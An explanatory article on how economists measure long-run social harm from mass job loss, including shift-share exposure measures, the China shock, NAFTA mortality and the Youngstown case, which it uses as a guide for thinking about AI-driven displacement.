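# Measuring slow social damage from AI job displacement, with lessons from deindustrialized regions

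## What is slow social damage, and how is it traced to lost jobs?

Slow social damage is harm to health, families, politics and public services that builds up over years after a region loses many jobs at once. The economic effects, such as layoffs, lower pay and closed shops, come sooner. Economists have measured slow social damage most thoroughly in the American regions that lost factory work to imports and robots from the 1990s onward. AI has renewed interest in this damage because it could take over office work as imports and robots took over factory work. Those regions can serve as a guide only if researchers can show which of their later troubles the job losses caused.

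Jick and Usher (2026) use Youngstown, an old steel town, as a warning in *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*. In September 1977 the Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company announced that it would close its largest mill, the Campbell Works. The usual count of jobs lost there is 5,000, but counts range from 4,200 (Macmillan's *Sources for America's History*) to more than 10,000 (*The Future of Cities*). The suburb of Campbell, home to most of the mill, lost 80 percent of its tax base. Other mills then closed, and the area lost about 50,000 jobs in steel and related industries, according to Russo and Linkon in *The Social Costs Of Deindustrialization*. In the 1990s, more than a decade after the first closure, the highest murder rate in the country alternated between Youngstown and Gary, Indiana. In July 2021 Youngstown's unemployment rate was still 10.3 percent, almost twice the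 national rate, and 35 percent of its residents were poor.

That sequence is suggestive, but it does not establish cause. Russo and Linkon report that people born between 1977 and 1984, the worst years of the closures, committed most of the area's murders in the 1990s. But young adults commit a large share of murders in any city, so the birth years alone prove little. Youngstown was also shrinking well before the mill closed. Its population fell from 166,689 in 1960 (Manhattan Institute, *How Stagnating Cities Can Prepare for the Future*) to about 115,000 by around 1980 (Streetsblog USA, *In a Growth-Oriented System, Youngstown, Ohio Struggles to Shrink*, 2011), and most of those two decades came before the closure. A simple chart of Youngstown after 1977 would therefore mix the effect of the closure with a decline already under way. To separate the two, researchers can compare places that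 lost many jobs with otherwise similar places that lost few.

### What researchers compare

Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs that worker's labor, whether the cause is imports, machines or AI. Researchers usually track its effect on a region through the employment rate, the share of adults with a job (papers call it the employment-to-population ratio). The unemployment rate is a poorer guide because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

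Researchers usually define a region as a commuting zone, a group of counties within which most residents both live and work. The United States has 741 commuting zones. Most studies of this kind use the 722 in the continental states, including *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026), which examines deaths after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The boundary matters because a study of a city alone would count a family that moved to the suburbs as a loss, even if the parents kept their jobs. Between about 1980 and 2020, the city of Youngstown lost nearly half its residents, while its metropolitan area lost about 20 percent.

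Exposure is how much of a region's or worker's activity a shock could affect. The number of exposed workers can be much larger than the number of jobs lost. Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* counts about 6 million American workers in the industries that faced the steepest rise in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. Estimates of the jobs lost to the China shock, the surge in those imports in the 1990s and 2000s, range from 1 to 2 million.

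Exposure to job loss can sometimes be recorded as a yes or no. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared manufacturing counties that lost a car assembly plant with those that kept theirs, and found that opioid overdose deaths rose more where the plant had closed. Exposure to imports and robots is harder to measure because they affect hundreds of industries to different degrees, and nearly every region has a few of those industries.

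### The shift-share measure

The shift-share measure turns one national shock into a separate exposure figure for each region. A researcher starts with the region's mix of jobs at some date before the shock. For each industry, the researcher then measures how hard the shock hit that industry across the whole country, multiplies this by the industry's share of local jobs, and adds up the results:

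Exposure of region r = Σ (share of r's jobs in industry i, before the shock) × (national shock to industry i), summed over all industries i

Alder and Birch are two invented towns with three industries each. The shock to each industry is the growth in imports, in thousands of dollars per worker.

| Industry | National shock | Alder's job share | Alder: share × shock | Birch's job share | Birch: share × shock |
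|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 20 | 30% | 6.00 | 5% | 1.00 |
| Machinery | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 35% | 1.75 |
| Services | 0 | 60% | 0.00 | 60% | 0.00 |
| **Exposure** | | | **6.50** | | **2.75** |

Both towns have 40 percent of their jobs in factories, but Alder's exposure is more than twice Birch's because Alder makes the goods that imports replaced. Suppose the employment rate then falls by 3.6 percentage points in Alder and 2.1 in Birch. Alder's fall is 1.5 points larger and its exposure is $3,750 per worker higher, so each extra $1,000 of imports per worker is associated with a further 0.4-point fall in the employment rate. A real study estimates this relationship by fitting a line to data from hundreds of commuting zones.

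The job shares have to come from before the shock. Afterward, Alder might have no furniture factories left, and a researcher using the later shares would record the worst-hit town as barely exposed.

Researchers also have to separate the causes of the national shock. American imports of Chinese furniture could rise because Chinese factories improved, or because American ones were failing for unrelated reasons. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, whose 2013 study of the China shock set the pattern for this research, used an instrument, a stand-in variable meant to capture only the outside cause. They measured the growth of Chinese imports in eight other high-income countries and used it to predict the exposure of American regions. A slump limited to American furniture makers would not show up in those countries' figures.

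### When the comparison is causal

Any such comparison assumes that more and less exposed regions would have followed similar paths without the shock, which nobody can observe. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) distinguishes two ways to defend this assumption.

One defense assumes that places with many furniture workers were following the same trend as places with few before imports arrived, and that furniture's share of local jobs is unrelated to any other cause of decline. The same must hold for every other industry in the sum.

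The other defense concerns the industry shocks, and the same three economists worked it out formally in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018). If a lottery decided how much import competition each industry got, a region's exposure would be an average of lottery numbers. Furniture towns may differ from machinery towns in many ways, but with enough industries in the lottery, those differences would not line up with exposure. Alder and Birch have only three industries between them, so one unlucky draw would determine the result, but actual studies use several hundred industries.

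Researchers disagree about which defense fits factory regions. Finkelstein and colleagues rely on the job shares. Borusyak and colleagues think industry job shares are too generic for this, since a large share of factory jobs exposes a town to imports, robots and any other trouble that affects the same factories. The leading studies of Chinese imports and of robots use much the same job shares from earlier years to measure two different shocks. The objection is serious but does not overturn the NAFTA results. Finkelstein and colleagues compared places with similar shares of manufacturing jobs, and their estimate held up when they accounted for Chinese imports and the opioid epidemic. Their result could still be spurious, but only if some other shock hit the same industries in the same years.

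Even if the shocks are random, the researcher has to control for each town's manufacturing share, separately in each period. Services faced no import shock, so a town with more factory work gets a higher exposure figure whatever the lottery numbers are, and American factory employment was already in long decline for reasons besides trade. Alder and Birch have equal factory shares, so comparing them doesn't require this control. When Borusyak and colleagues added it for the China shock, the estimated job losses shrank, especially in total employment.

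The most common check is for pre-trends. The researcher tests whether a region's later exposure predicts changes there before the shock. It should not, and Youngstown's population would fail this test. In the NAFTA study, death rates and employment rates in more and less exposed places moved together from 1986 to 1993 and began to diverge only after the agreement took effect in 1994. The car-plant study passed a similar test. WHYY reported that overdose deaths had followed similar trends in both groups of counties before the closures.

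Balance tests work on the same principle. A researcher checks whether, before the shock, exposed regions had unusual numbers of graduates, immigrants or routine jobs, and whether the industries that China entered had unusually low wages, low skill levels or heavy investment in computers. The China-shock data pass most of these tests. Passing makes a hidden cause less likely, but neither kind of test can detect a cause that begins at the same time as the shock.

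### Overstated precision

A sound comparison can still overstate how certain its result is. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) showed this in *Shift-Share Designs*, using the real job shares of 722 commuting zones in 1990 and the real changes in employment and wages between 2000 and 2007. They replaced the import shock for each of 396 manufacturing industries with a random number, and repeated the exercise 30,000 times. Random numbers have no effect on employment, so a correct test at the 5 percent level should report an effect in about 5 percent of the trials. For the employment rate, one standard method reported a significant effect in 48.5 percent of them. A more cautious method, which allows for links between zones in the same state, did so in 38.1 percent. For manufacturing employment, the highest rate was above 55 percent.

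This happens because the same economic shocks affect regions with similar industries, however far apart they are. If the price of timber jumps, furniture towns in North Carolina and Mississippi are both hurt, and a method that treats them as independent evidence counts one event twice. The fake estimates averaged zero, as they should, so the flaw was in the margins of error rather than the estimates.

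Adão and colleagues calculated wider margins of error that allow for these links. Applied to the China shock, their method widened the confidence intervals by 23 to 66 percent. The effects on local labor markets remained statistically significant, though their size became less certain. Results that were barely significant under the older methods are more doubtful. The conventional margins are adequate if the job shares are truly unrelated to other causes of decline, but too narrow if the argument rests on random industry shocks.

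### What happens to every region alike

Even a perfect shift-share study estimates only a relative effect, the difference between more and less exposed regions. In the invented example, each unit of exposure lowered the employment rate by 0.4 points. That accounts for 2.6 points of the fall in Alder and 1.1 points in Birch, leaving 1 point unexplained in each town. The remaining point could be a national effect of the imports, such as weaker spending across the country, or unrelated to them, and the comparison can't show which because its estimate would be 0.4 in both cases.

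Economists call this the missing intercept, after the constant term in the fitted line. It matters when researchers multiply a regional estimate by average exposure to get a national total, because the total is right only if regions with no exposure were unaffected. The total can overstate or understate the harm, since regional comparisons miss both nationwide losses and nationwide gains, such as lower prices from cheap imports. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own national calculation but judge that it matters little for NAFTA.

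If a shock hits every region at once, comparisons between regions could miss most of its effect. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had about 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone. For AI, the ten most exposed zones have only about 1.2 times the average exposure, measured by the share of work tasks that AI could complete in half the time or less. The group finds this reassuring because local economies absorb scattered job losses more easily than concentrated ones. But such small differences between regions also make the damage harder to measure. AI could do considerable harm nationwide that the methods used to find the effects of the China shock would barely detect.

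### Who stays and who leaves

Migration can distort a region's rates even when the comparison is otherwise sound, because a rate depends on who remains. Suppose Alder has 10,000 residents and 100 deaths a year, or 1,000 per 100,000. After the factories close, 1,000 healthy people move away, of whom about two would have died each year. Alder now has 98 deaths a year among 9,000 residents, so its death rate has risen by 9 percent without anyone's health getting worse.

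Part of this distortion comes from age, since young people move more readily. Age-adjusted mortality, a death rate recalculated for a fixed mix of ages, removes that part. The correction matters in a place like Youngstown, where Mahoning Trumbull Community Health Partners (2025) put the median age in the two surrounding counties at 43.3, against 39.9 for Ohio. It does not account for the possibility that, among people of the same age, the healthier ones left.

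Inaccurate population counts can have the opposite effect. Between censuses, local populations are estimates, and if the estimate for Alder misses the departures, its 98 deaths are divided by 10,000 people and the death rate seems to fall. Departures can also distort employment rates. If 6,000 of a town's 10,000 adults have jobs and 500 lose them, the employment rate drops from 60 to 55 percent. If those 500 then leave, the rate climbs back to nearly 58 percent, even though nobody has found work.

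Finkelstein and colleagues looked for such movements after NAFTA and found no net loss of population in the more exposed places and no change in the mix of ages and sexes. That is good evidence against a large distortion. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that healthier or better-educated residents left and others of the same age replaced them, and the population counts they used do not record education.

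The surest way around the problem is to follow people instead of places, so that a man who moves to Texas stays in the study. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter did this with Pennsylvania men who lost long-held jobs in the mass layoffs of the early 1980s. But a study of laid-off workers omits the harm to neighbors who never lost a job, such as the shopkeeper without customers or the pensioner whose town has cut its ambulance service.

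## Why did places that lost factory jobs fail to recover?

In the American regions that the China shock hit hardest, few people moved away, and many stopped working. Service jobs eventually arrived, but most went to people who had never worked in the factories. Economists had once expected a town that lost its factories to adjust within a few years. They thought some laid-off workers would move to places with more work, others would find local service jobs, and the remaining losses would spread thinly across the country.

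### How large the losses were, and how long they lasted

Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 study covered 1990 to 2007, when the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell by a third. Its main estimates, cited in *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London, 2026), compare a region at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th. The employment rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points more in the more exposed region, and wage and salary income fell by about 2 percent more.

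Chinese imports were still rising when that study's data ended, so it could not show whether the losses would fade. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extended the record to 2019. By then the shock had long stopped growing. China supplied 23.4 percent of American manufactured imports in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018. The paper estimated the effect on 722 commuting zones separately for successively longer periods, from 2001–2002 to 2001–2019. If regions were recovering, the effect would be smaller over the longer periods.

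Employment in American regions exposed to Chinese import competition had hardly recovered by 2019. Exposure here means the rise in Chinese imports per decade, as a percentage of the American market for the same goods. Each extra percentage point of exposure lowered the share of working-age adults in manufacturing by 1.45 points by 2007, 1.90 points by 2015 and 1.79 points by 2019. It also left the overall employment rate 1.74 points lower in 2019. Average exposure was 0.89 points, which implies that a typical region's employment rate ended about 1.5 points below that of a region with no exposure.

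Autor and colleagues also calculated that Chinese imports explain about 55 percent of the national fall in the share of working-age adults employed in manufacturing. That figure is less certain than the regional estimates because it is a national total built up from regional comparisons. In a published comment, Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the national decline the import shock explains, but added that these doubts did not weaken the findings on the hardest-hit communities.

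Robots caused smaller losses of the same kind. The United States added about one industrial robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated each region's exposure to robots with a shift-share measure based on their spread through industries in Europe, where adoption was ahead. The average region's employment rate fell by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a region with no exposure. The employment loss is about a quarter of the estimate for Chinese imports, although the two estimates cover different years.

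Each robot reduced local employment by about six jobs. The national loss was about 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots also made goods cheaper and raised profits for people in other regions. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of how regions trade with each other. The local estimate is fairly reliable, since the exposed regions had followed no unusual trend between 1970 and 1990 and the result did not depend on the car industry, which used 38 percent of all robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar job losses from computers or other machinery, which suggests that the harm came from replacing workers in particular tasks rather than from investment in general.

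### From layoffs to lasting joblessness

The first layoffs were in a few industries, such as textiles, clothing, furniture, electronics and toys. Many of these industries had clustered in small and medium-sized towns in the Southeast and Midwest. The losses then spread to suppliers, since a furniture plant that closes stops buying lumber, screws and glue, often from nearby firms. In earlier work that Autor and colleagues review, industries lost jobs when their customers faced Chinese competition but were little affected when their suppliers did.

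Laid-off workers also spend less, which causes other people to lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment in construction, retail and personal services, which use few industrial robots. The China shock had the same effect, but mainly in regions with few college graduates. In those regions, each point of exposure cut manufacturing employment by 1.74 points and total employment by 2.47 points, so about 0.7 points of the loss was outside manufacturing. Falling house prices may have slowed recovery further, since many new business owners borrow against their homes.

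In the 2021 paper, exposure had no statistically clear effect on the size of the working-age population as a whole, even though migration out of the affected regions should have relieved the pressure. The exceptions were immigrants and people aged 25 to 39. Over 19 years, the number of people aged 25 to 39 grew about 3.9 percentage points less in a region at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

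Population counts cannot show whether more people left or fewer came, so Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked payroll, tax and census records for nearly all private-sector employees in 43 states and followed the workers from 2000 to 2019. In regions one standard deviation above average in exposure, which the shock hit hard but not exceptionally so, workers became less likely to take a job elsewhere. Arrivals of workers from other regions fell by about twice as much as departures, so migration reduced local employment only because fewer newcomers came.

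It is unclear why workers stayed. They may have lacked the money to move or depended on family nearby, and cheaper housing gave them a reason to stay. The places where they might have looked for work were often losing factory jobs too. Autor and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

Few people moved away or found other work, so most of the adjustment came from people leaving employment. The 2021 estimates imply that about 86 percent of the loss in manufacturing employment carried through to the overall employment rate. Government payments rose in exposed regions, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, which people usually receive after retiring or qualifying as disabled. These payments replaced little of the lost income. Between 2000 and 2019, personal income per head grew about 1.8 percentage points less in a region at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the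 25th.

Coal regions had already followed a similar path. American coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. In 2006 employment rates were still measurably lower in the regions that had depended most on coal, and their populations did not begin to shrink until about 25 years after the decline started. The regions hit hardest by the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 recovered better. By 2016 they had reversed more than two-thirds of their drop in employment, though that progress then stalled, and they were attracting people again. Three episodes are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a region recovers more easily from a deep recession than from the permanent loss of an industry.

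### Jobs came back, but for other people

The payroll records showed a rebound that the 2021 paper missed. The table gives Autor and colleagues' estimates for a region with exposure one standard deviation above average, compared with an average region. The job figures are percentages of the working-age population in 2000.

| Change since 2000, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
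| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The employment rate fell even though the number of jobs rose, because the working-age population grew faster. Suppose a town has 10,000 working-age adults and 6,000 of them have jobs, an employment rate of 60 percent. If it gains 200 jobs and 500 adults, the rate drops to 59 percent. These proportions are close to those in the study, which found that the working-age population grew about 5 percent more in exposed regions than elsewhere.

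This conflicts with the 2021 paper, which found that population was flat or slightly falling. The two studies adjusted for earlier population trends in different ways. When the 2025 study added controls for growth between 1970 and 1990, or for the age mix in 1990, the extra growth shrank to about 3 percent. The size of the rebound is therefore uncertain, though neither study found the large exodus that economists had expected. In the newer data, the one-point gap in the 2019 employment rate is no longer statistically significant, so some exposed regions may have been close to recovery by then.

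Former factory workers filled few of the new jobs. Workers who moved from manufacturing into local services account for only about 0.2 points of the 1.4-point drop in factory employment, and for an even smaller share of the growth in services. Most of the new workers had been children in 2000 or were adults, many of them immigrants, who had no recorded job in these states that year. Women and American-born Hispanic workers were heavily represented. More than half of the gross job gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. About 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs that would have ranked in the bottom third of earnings in 2000, and only 6 percent was in jobs that would have ranked in the top third.

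Autor and colleagues suggest that the region's aging residents created some of this work. Former factory workers who stayed eventually qualified for Social Security and Medicare, which brought outside money into the region and paid for nurses and care workers. Younger people moved in for those jobs, and their children needed teachers. The numbers of children and older people both grew, which fits this account, but the study did not test it directly.

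More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never took factory jobs. A program limited to laid-off workers would miss them. For example, it would not help a 20-year-old without a degree who would once have followed a parent into the furniture plant and now has to look for worse-paid work.

### Which workers lost most

Among people who already had factory jobs in 2000, the employment rate in exposed regions had fallen by nearly one percentage point more than elsewhere by 2010, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. Their job quality did not recover in the same way. Workers who had started in high-paying manufacturing industries were still less likely to work in a high-paying industry of any kind.

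Low-paid workers fared worst. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the lowest-paid third of manufacturing workers in the most exposed industries lost about 1.2 years of initial earnings over 16 years, relative to similar workers in less exposed industries. The middle third lost much less, and the top third almost nothing. High-paid workers tended to leave early for other firms or industries without losing much pay. Low-paid workers more often stayed until a mass layoff, then took a worse job or stopped working.

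Short tenure and a history of irregular work also made the damage worse. Industry-wide averages don't show these differences. Even people who kept their jobs could lose out. Autor and colleagues found that middle-paid workers who stayed in manufacturing in the same region became less likely to rise into the top third of earners.

The losses were also uneven by sex and race. Women held about a third of manufacturing jobs in 2000 but accounted for nearly half of the decline, partly because the textile industry collapsed. Black workers without a degree accounted for almost as much of the net employment loss as white workers without one, although Black workers held only 9 percent of manufacturing jobs and white workers 69 percent.

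### Why some places did better

In a 2019 paper on the years 1992 to 2012, Nicholas Bloom, Kyle Handley, André Kurmann and Philip Luck reported that employment outside manufacturing grew faster in regions with more import competition, which challenged the view that exposed regions simply lost jobs. Autor and colleagues did not find this faster growth in their own data. They did confirm the paper's finding that job losses lasted in regions with few graduates, while regions with many graduates eventually gained more jobs than they had lost.

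Using records of individual workplaces, Bloom and the same co-authors found in 2024 that about 40 percent of the shift from manufacturing to other work that imports caused between 1997 and 2007 took place within companies. A firm might close a factory in one region and expand its offices in another. The company replaces factory jobs with service jobs, but the 2025 payroll study found that the people who lost the factory jobs rarely got the new ones. That study also found a later rebound in service jobs, which brings Autor's group closer to Bloom's on the number of jobs, though not on what happened to the workers.

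Education explains much of the difference between regions. In the more educated half of the 2021 sample, total employment rates eventually rose with exposure, and income per head had recovered by 2016. In the less educated half, the losses in employment and income persisted. The comparison can mislead, however, because the rise in employment rates came more from people leaving than from new jobs. Each point of exposure cut the working-age population by about 9 percent in the more educated half but did not reduce the population in the less educated half.

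Imports hit two areas of North Carolina, North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, harder than 95 percent of the country, but their workforces were very different. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age adults in North Hickory worked in manufacturing and 16 percent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17 percent and 34 percent in Raleigh-Cary. North Hickory also relied on a narrow range of industries, which may have deepened its losses. Across the country, regions with more specialized economies seem to have done worse, but for most outcomes the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

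Evidence from abroad also points to education. *The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) followed 1,993 cities in the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany and Japan after manufacturing employment peaked in each country. The peaks ranged from the 1970s in the United States and Britain to the 1990s in Germany and Japan. In all six countries, cities that had relied more on manufacturing had weaker job growth afterward, but a significant number regained at least as many jobs as they had lost.

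Cities with more graduates recovered faster, and the gap widened over time. Graduates might have chosen cities that were already likely to prosper, so Gagliardi and colleagues predicted each city's share of graduates from its driving distance to historical colleges and universities. Using this prediction, they found that a one-standard-deviation higher share of graduates raised employment growth by 9.1 percentage points per decade. Part of the gain came from services that employ many skilled workers. The method relies on old universities affecting later growth only by raising the number of graduates. But a university can also bring in hospitals, research money and students who spend locally, so the estimated effect of graduates may include some of those benefits.

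A university does not guarantee recovery either. Boston rebuilt its economy around medicine and biomedical research, and Pittsburgh around health care, robotics and software. Philadelphia also has major universities, but it struggled after its industries declined. Even where education helped a region, it did not necessarily help its laid-off factory workers. In the American regions exposed to Chinese imports, college graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net jobs added by 2019, while more than three-quarters of manufacturing workers in 2000 had no four-year degree.

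## Do job losses in a region raise its death rate?

Losing factory jobs raises a region's death rate, yet recessions, which also destroy jobs, usually lower it. Researchers have linked higher mortality to plant closures, mass layoffs and Chinese imports in the United States, and to layoffs in Denmark, the Netherlands and Brazil. But in 2000 the economist Christopher Ruhm showed that American death rates tend to fall in recessions, and others have found the same in Canada and several European countries.

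Mortality also fell during the Great Recession, consistent with Ruhm's findings. Amy Finkelstein, Matthew Notowidigdo and two co-authors estimated in 2025 that each one-percentage-point drop in a region's employment rate lowered its age-adjusted mortality by about 0.5 percent. Death rates fell by a similar percentage at every age, so most of the people who lived longer were elderly people with no job to lose. Ruhm found that suicides rose with unemployment, even though fatal heart attacks fell.

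Finkelstein and colleagues tried to reconcile these results in their 2026 study of NAFTA and concluded that the effect on mortality depends on which jobs disappear.

### Deaths after NAFTA

From 1994, NAFTA gradually removed American tariffs on Mexican goods. The average tariff was only about 2 percent, and the general expectation was a small gain for the United States. Some industries had much more to lose than others, so Finkelstein and colleagues calculated an exposure score for each commuting zone:

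Exposure of region r = Σ (share of r's jobs in industry i, 1980) × (Mexico's export strength in industry i, 1990) × (US tariff on industry i, 1990), summed over all industries i

Mexico's export strength in an industry is roughly its share of world exports in that industry divided by its share of all world exports, excluding sales to the United States. An industry adds much to a region's exposure score only if Mexico was already selling that industry's products to other countries and American tariffs had been limiting their sale in the United States. The Southeast was especially exposed, as were parts of the Midwest such as Michigan.

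From 1994 to 2008, annual age-adjusted mortality rose by an average of 1.9 percent more in the most exposed quarter of regions than in the least exposed quarter. The average American lived in a region with about a third of that difference in exposure, which implies an average rise of 0.68 percent (95 percent confidence interval: about 0.3 to just over 1 percent). At the 1993 death rate, that is about six extra deaths a year per 100,000 people.

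Even before NAFTA, the most exposed quarter of regions had about 42 more deaths per 100,000 people than the least exposed quarter. If unusually high death rates tend to fall back toward the average, that would have hidden some of NAFTA's effect, so the earlier gap does not undermine the result.

Every age group was affected. The table shows how much more mortality rose in the most exposed quarter of regions than in the least exposed.

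| Age in 1994 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| 25–44 | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| 45–64 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Men aged 25 to 44 had the largest percentage rise in death rate, and they also lost the most employment. But few people that age die in any year, so even a large percentage rise adds few deaths. People over 65 accounted for about half of the extra deaths, men aged 25 to 64 for about a third, and people under 25 for a little under a tenth.

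Most of the extra deaths among the elderly can't be a direct result of losing a job. Three-quarters of these deaths were among women, mainly widows. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the widows lost financial help when their children or grandchildren lost work. In national surveys, widows over 65 received about twice as much money from younger relatives as married women of the same age did. That fits the explanation, but the researchers did not observe the payments stopping.

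In 2009, Sullivan and von Wachter found that the laid-off Pennsylvania men they followed had roughly 7 to 17 percent higher odds of dying over the decades after the layoffs. Finkelstein and colleagues converted their own result into the same terms. They found that a one-point drop in the employment rate after NAFTA raised mortality by about 1.5 percent. Most displaced workers find other jobs, so a drop of that size corresponds to about 10 percent of workers losing theirs. Dividing the 1.5 percent rise by that 10 percent share gives a 15 percent rise in mortality per displaced worker, which is within the Pennsylvania range.

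The match is weaker evidence than it seems because the conversion attributes every extra death in a region to its displaced workers, although about half of those who died were past retirement age. The match does show that the size of the NAFTA estimate is plausible.

Deaths from nearly all major causes rose after NAFTA, especially those from infectious disease. Deaths of despair (drug overdose, suicide and alcohol-related disease) also rose, but they were a very small share of the total. Surveys also recorded more smoking and more people in fair or poor health. More people aged 45 to 64 had Medicare, presumably because more of them qualified for disability benefits.

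Finkelstein and colleagues also asked whether the extra deaths outweighed NAFTA's economic benefits. They started from an earlier estimate that the agreement raised real wages by 0.11 percent, and used this approximation:

Net effect ≈ gain in real wages + change in life expectancy × (value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption + 1)

The added 1 comes from the paper's assumption about how much people dislike risk. For a 45-year-old man, NAFTA cut remaining life expectancy by about 0.093 percent, equivalent to 3 in every 100 men each losing a year of life. If a year of life is worth two years of consumption, the loss is three times that percentage, or 0.28 percent. Subtracting it from the 0.11 percent gain from cheaper goods leaves a net effect of −0.17 percent. If a year of life is worth five years of consumption, the net effect is −0.45 percent. The calculation is only an illustration because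 it adds regional estimates into a national total and leaves out some possible benefits of trade. Still, even a small rise in mortality can cancel the gain from cheaper goods when that gain is also small.

### Why factory jobs may be different

The Great Recession destroyed factory jobs in some places and mostly other jobs elsewhere. Finkelstein and colleagues used this variation to test whether the type of job lost affected death rates. They split each region's fall in employment between 2007 and 2009 into manufacturing and everything else, then followed its death rate until 2016. A one-percentage-point fall in the manufacturing employment rate raised mortality by 1.4 percent, while the same fall in other employment lowered it by 1.1 percent.

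Only about 15 percent of the jobs lost in the recession were in manufacturing. A one-point fall in employment therefore changed the death rate by about 0.15 × 1.4 − 0.85 × 1.1, or −0.7 percent, which is close to the direct estimate for those years. On the same figures, a downturn would leave the death rate unchanged if about 44 percent of the lost jobs were in manufacturing.

Finkelstein and colleagues then used the recession results to predict the effect of other job losses. The table gives the change in mortality for each one-point fall in the overall employment rate.

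| Source of job losses | Share in manufacturing | Predicted from the recession | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local ups and downs | 33% | −0.3% | −0.4% |
| NAFTA | 82% | +1.1% | +1.4% |
| Chinese imports | 91% | +1.4% | +1.5% |

The predictions are close, but the margin of error for the NAFTA one includes zero. The recession comparison accounts for permanent differences between regions and for national trends, but not for other local changes after 2007. The effect of lost factory jobs was 0.4 percent in 2007–2009 and 1.8 percent in 2010–2016, when heroin and then fentanyl were spreading quickly through parts of the industrial Midwest and Northeast. Some of those later deaths could be due to the drug trade rather than the recession. Drugs probably don't explain the whole contrast, because the NAFTA data show much the same effect per lost job and end in 2008, before fentanyl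 arrived.

Nobody has established why factory jobs would be different. Factories employ many men in their prime working years, so who loses the jobs may matter more than the industry. Finkelstein and colleagues tested this by splitting the recession's job losses by age and sex as well as by industry. Mortality rose where factory jobs disappeared and fell where other jobs disappeared, whether or not prime-age men had held them. This counts against the idea, although the researchers had to use survey data to estimate who had held the lost jobs.

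Another possibility is job rent, the amount by which a job pays more than the worker's next best option. Factory workers have tended to have higher wages, longer tenure and more union protection than other workers, so a laid-off machinist may lose more than a laid-off waiter. If job rent is the cause, AI could do similar harm by replacing well-paid office workers. Finkelstein and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation and did not test it.

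Whether job losses are permanent might also matter. In Pierce and Schott's 2016 draft of *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, a rise of 2.6 percentage points in unemployment from Chinese competition increased suicides by 29 percent. Ruhm had found an increase of only 2.7 percent for a rise of 2.1 percentage points in ordinary unemployment. Pierce and Schott thought the results might differ because jobs lost to trade do not come back when the economy recovers, or because they studied counties while Ruhm studied whole states. Factory job losses may also have been more permanent than others in the Great Recession, which could explain some of the contrast between industries.

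None of these ideas explains why losing other jobs would save lives. One possible explanation is that the air gets cleaner in a slump. Finkelstein and colleagues looked for a change in pollution after NAFTA and found none, but complete air-quality records existed for only 234 counties.

### Which deaths rose after the opening to China?

Until 2000, American tariffs on Chinese goods could have jumped to levels set in 1930 in any year that the government failed to renew China's trade status. In October 2000 Congress made the lower tariffs permanent. The rates themselves did not change, but companies could now move production to China without risking a sudden increase. Pierce and Schott measured a county's exposure by the size of the tariff increase that the law ruled out, weighted by the county's mix of jobs in 1990. Nearly all the differences between industries in the size of that increase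 came from the 1930 tariffs, which lawmakers could not have chosen to protect industries that were failing in the 1990s.

The main result changed between drafts. In the 2016 draft, it was that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised the suicide rate by 4 percent. Accidental poisonings, which include overdoses, also rose, but that estimate was sensitive to the choice of control variables. Fatal heart attacks fell. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Trade with China a Factor in Rising Mortality* criticized the draft for not reporting an effect on total deaths. It pointed out that exposed counties had 0.42 more suicides per 100,000 people but 2.69 fewer fatal heart attacks, which would mean that exposure to trade reduced deaths from those two causes combined.

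Two years later, the main result in Pierce and Schott's revised *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2018) was about drug overdoses. They estimated that the same difference in exposure added 2 to 3 overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year, compared with an average of 5 in 2000. They no longer found a clear effect on suicide, alcohol-related liver disease, or any of 16 broad groups of internal illness, such as cancer. The published version (Pierce and Schott, 2020) also emphasizes overdoses, specifically among white Americans.

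These revisions make the link to suicide doubtful, and other studies do not settle the question. Suicides rose after NAFTA and in places where robots replaced workers. *Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites*, which covers 704 commuting zones, reports lower suicide rates where more people work in manufacturing. But the association was stronger for women than for men, which is hard to explain by the loss of factory jobs, since men held most of them. This kind of comparison also cannot separate the effect of factory work from the effects of other features of factory towns.

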